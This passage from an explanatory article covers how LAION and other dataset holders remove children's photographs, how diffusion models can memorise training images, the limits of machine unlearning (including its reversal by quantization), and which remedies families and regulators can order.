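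LAION could use hash lists to check the whole collection for abuse images, but no organisation keeps a list of ordinary family photographs, so it could remove only those that Human Rights Watch had found by hand. Human Rights Watch sent LAION 399 links. LAION judged that only some contained private information but removed every one that matched an entry in the dataset, and Human Rights Watch confirmed that the photographs it had identified were gone. A family photograph that Human Rights Watch did not find is still in the new version, even if it names the child, unless it was removed for another reason.

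People who downloaded the old list have to clean it themselves. LAION suggests deleting every entry that is missing from the new version. This also removes the photographs that Human Rights Watch reported. Comparing the two versions does not reveal which links led to abuse images, because the deleted entries include tens of millions of harmless ones. Researchers who want the new version must state their affiliation and agree to conditions, so LAION should have a better idea of who holds it.

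### How often withdrawal fails

In both cases, copies survived after the original was taken down. This doesn't show that withdrawal usually fails, because both datasets were popular, which is why people had copied them and why journalists and researchers later looked for the copies. When a dataset is withdrawn after ten people have downloaded it and none has shared it, nobody writes an article about it. Failures can also go unnoticed, when a copy sits on a private server and its owner never publishes anything.

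The two cases are better evidence of what can go wrong and how long a repair takes than of how often withdrawal fails. The autism photographs were still in use four years after Kaggle removed them. LAION took its list down within a day of learning of the problem but needed eight months to clean it. To estimate a failure rate, researchers would have to list withdrawn datasets without knowing how each had turned out, then search for copies and new papers using them at set times, such as one and five years after withdrawal.

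### Pictures that a trained model can reproduce

Removing a picture from a dataset does not change a model that has already trained on it. Training an image generator repeatedly adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at producing pictures like those in the dataset. The generator does not store the pictures as files, and most have only a slight effect on the weights, but it can reproduce a few almost exactly.

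Carlini, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, tested whether Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on LAION data, could reproduce its training pictures. They took the 350,000 most duplicated training pictures and generated 500 images from each picture's caption. If many of the 500 were nearly identical, they compared them with the original. They found near-copies of 94 training pictures by a strict pixel measure and 109 by eye. More than half showed a recognisable person.

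That is about one in 3,700, even among the pictures most likely to be memorised. Most of the recovered pictures had appeared at least 100 times in the training data, and all had appeared at least ten times. A school photograph that appears once is therefore at much lower risk than one from a news story that a hundred websites reprinted, such as a report about an ill or missing child. Some risk remains, because Google's Imagen model reproduced three of the 500 most unusual pictures the team tried, each of which had appeared only once. Stable Diffusion reproduced none of the 10,000 most unusual pictures.

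Most of the images the team extracted were tiny and came from small models trained on only 50,000 pictures. After the team removed duplicates from that set and trained again, it could still extract 986 images, down from 1,280.

Software that classifies faces as autistic or non-autistic carries less of this risk because it produces a label instead of a picture. Deleting it would also do very little harm, since a model trained on unverified diagnoses has no medical value.

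### Making a model forget

Human Rights Watch states that models trained on the earlier LAION dataset "cannot forget the now removed images". Retraining without the pictures would produce a model free of them, but this is very expensive for a large generator. Researchers have therefore tried to modify trained models so that they behave as if they had never seen certain data, an approach called machine unlearning.

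Alberti, Hasanaliyev and colleagues (2025), in *Data Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, developed a way to remove individual pictures from a trained model. Their method continues training so that the model gets worse at reproducing the chosen pictures but stays good at the rest. They tried it on models trained on handwritten digits and celebrity portraits, and on Stable Diffusion, where it reduced memorisation for nearly 90% of the prompts they tested.

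So Human Rights Watch's statement is too absolute, but close to the truth for most families. The method failed for about one prompt in ten. It also requires someone to discover that a particular child's photograph is in the training data, and the developer then has to obtain a copy of the photograph that the family wants gone. Anyone can download Stable Diffusion's weights, so changing the official version would not alter the copies that people already have.

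Unlearning can also hide information without removing it. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested language models that had been trained with existing methods to forget chosen texts. On average, the models that had also been trained to keep their other abilities retained 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose. That figure rose to 83% when the researchers rounded the models' weights to four bits each, which people often do to run a model on a smaller computer.

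This happens because unlearning changes the weights only slightly. If it changes a weight from 0.52 to 0.47 and the compressed model can store only multiples of 0.25, both values round to 0.5 and compression undoes the change. Unlearning methods keep their changes small because large ones would damage the model's other abilities. The experiment used text, so its figures may not apply to image generators, but a developer who promises that a model no longer retains a child's picture should also test the compressed version.

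### Who can order each remedy

| Remedy | Who can order it | What it reaches | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting the source picture | Whoever controls the web page, or a court or regulator | The page, and every link to it | Downloaded copies, captions in old lists, trained models |
| Taking down or cleaning a dataset | Its owner or the site that hosts it | New downloads | Earlier downloads and copies on other sites |
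| Recalling copies | The owner can ask, and a regulator can order a holder it has identified | Holders who are known and comply | Everyone else |
| Retracting or removing a paper | The journal's editors and publisher | The findings, and printed faces if the publisher removes them | The dataset and saved copies of the paper |
| Retraining or deleting a model | Its developer, or a regulator | That version of the model | Weights that others have downloaded, and other models |

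Families directly control only the first of these, and often not even that if a school or hired photographer posted the picture. They can ask for the others, and in Europe they can complain to a data protection authority. In a December 2024 opinion, the EDPB said that an authority could order a developer to erase unlawfully processed data or, if necessary, the whole dataset or the model.

In a 2022 settlement, the US Federal Trade Commission required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to delete data that its Kurbo app had collected from children under 13 without parental permission, and to destroy any algorithms built with that data. The case relied on COPPA, which would not help a family whose photographs a stranger had scraped from a blog.

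Families can help compilers find a child's picture in a dataset by saving the original file and its web address before deleting the picture from the web. LAION found the entries it removed by comparing files and addresses, and a compiler who has neither is unlikely to find one picture among billions.
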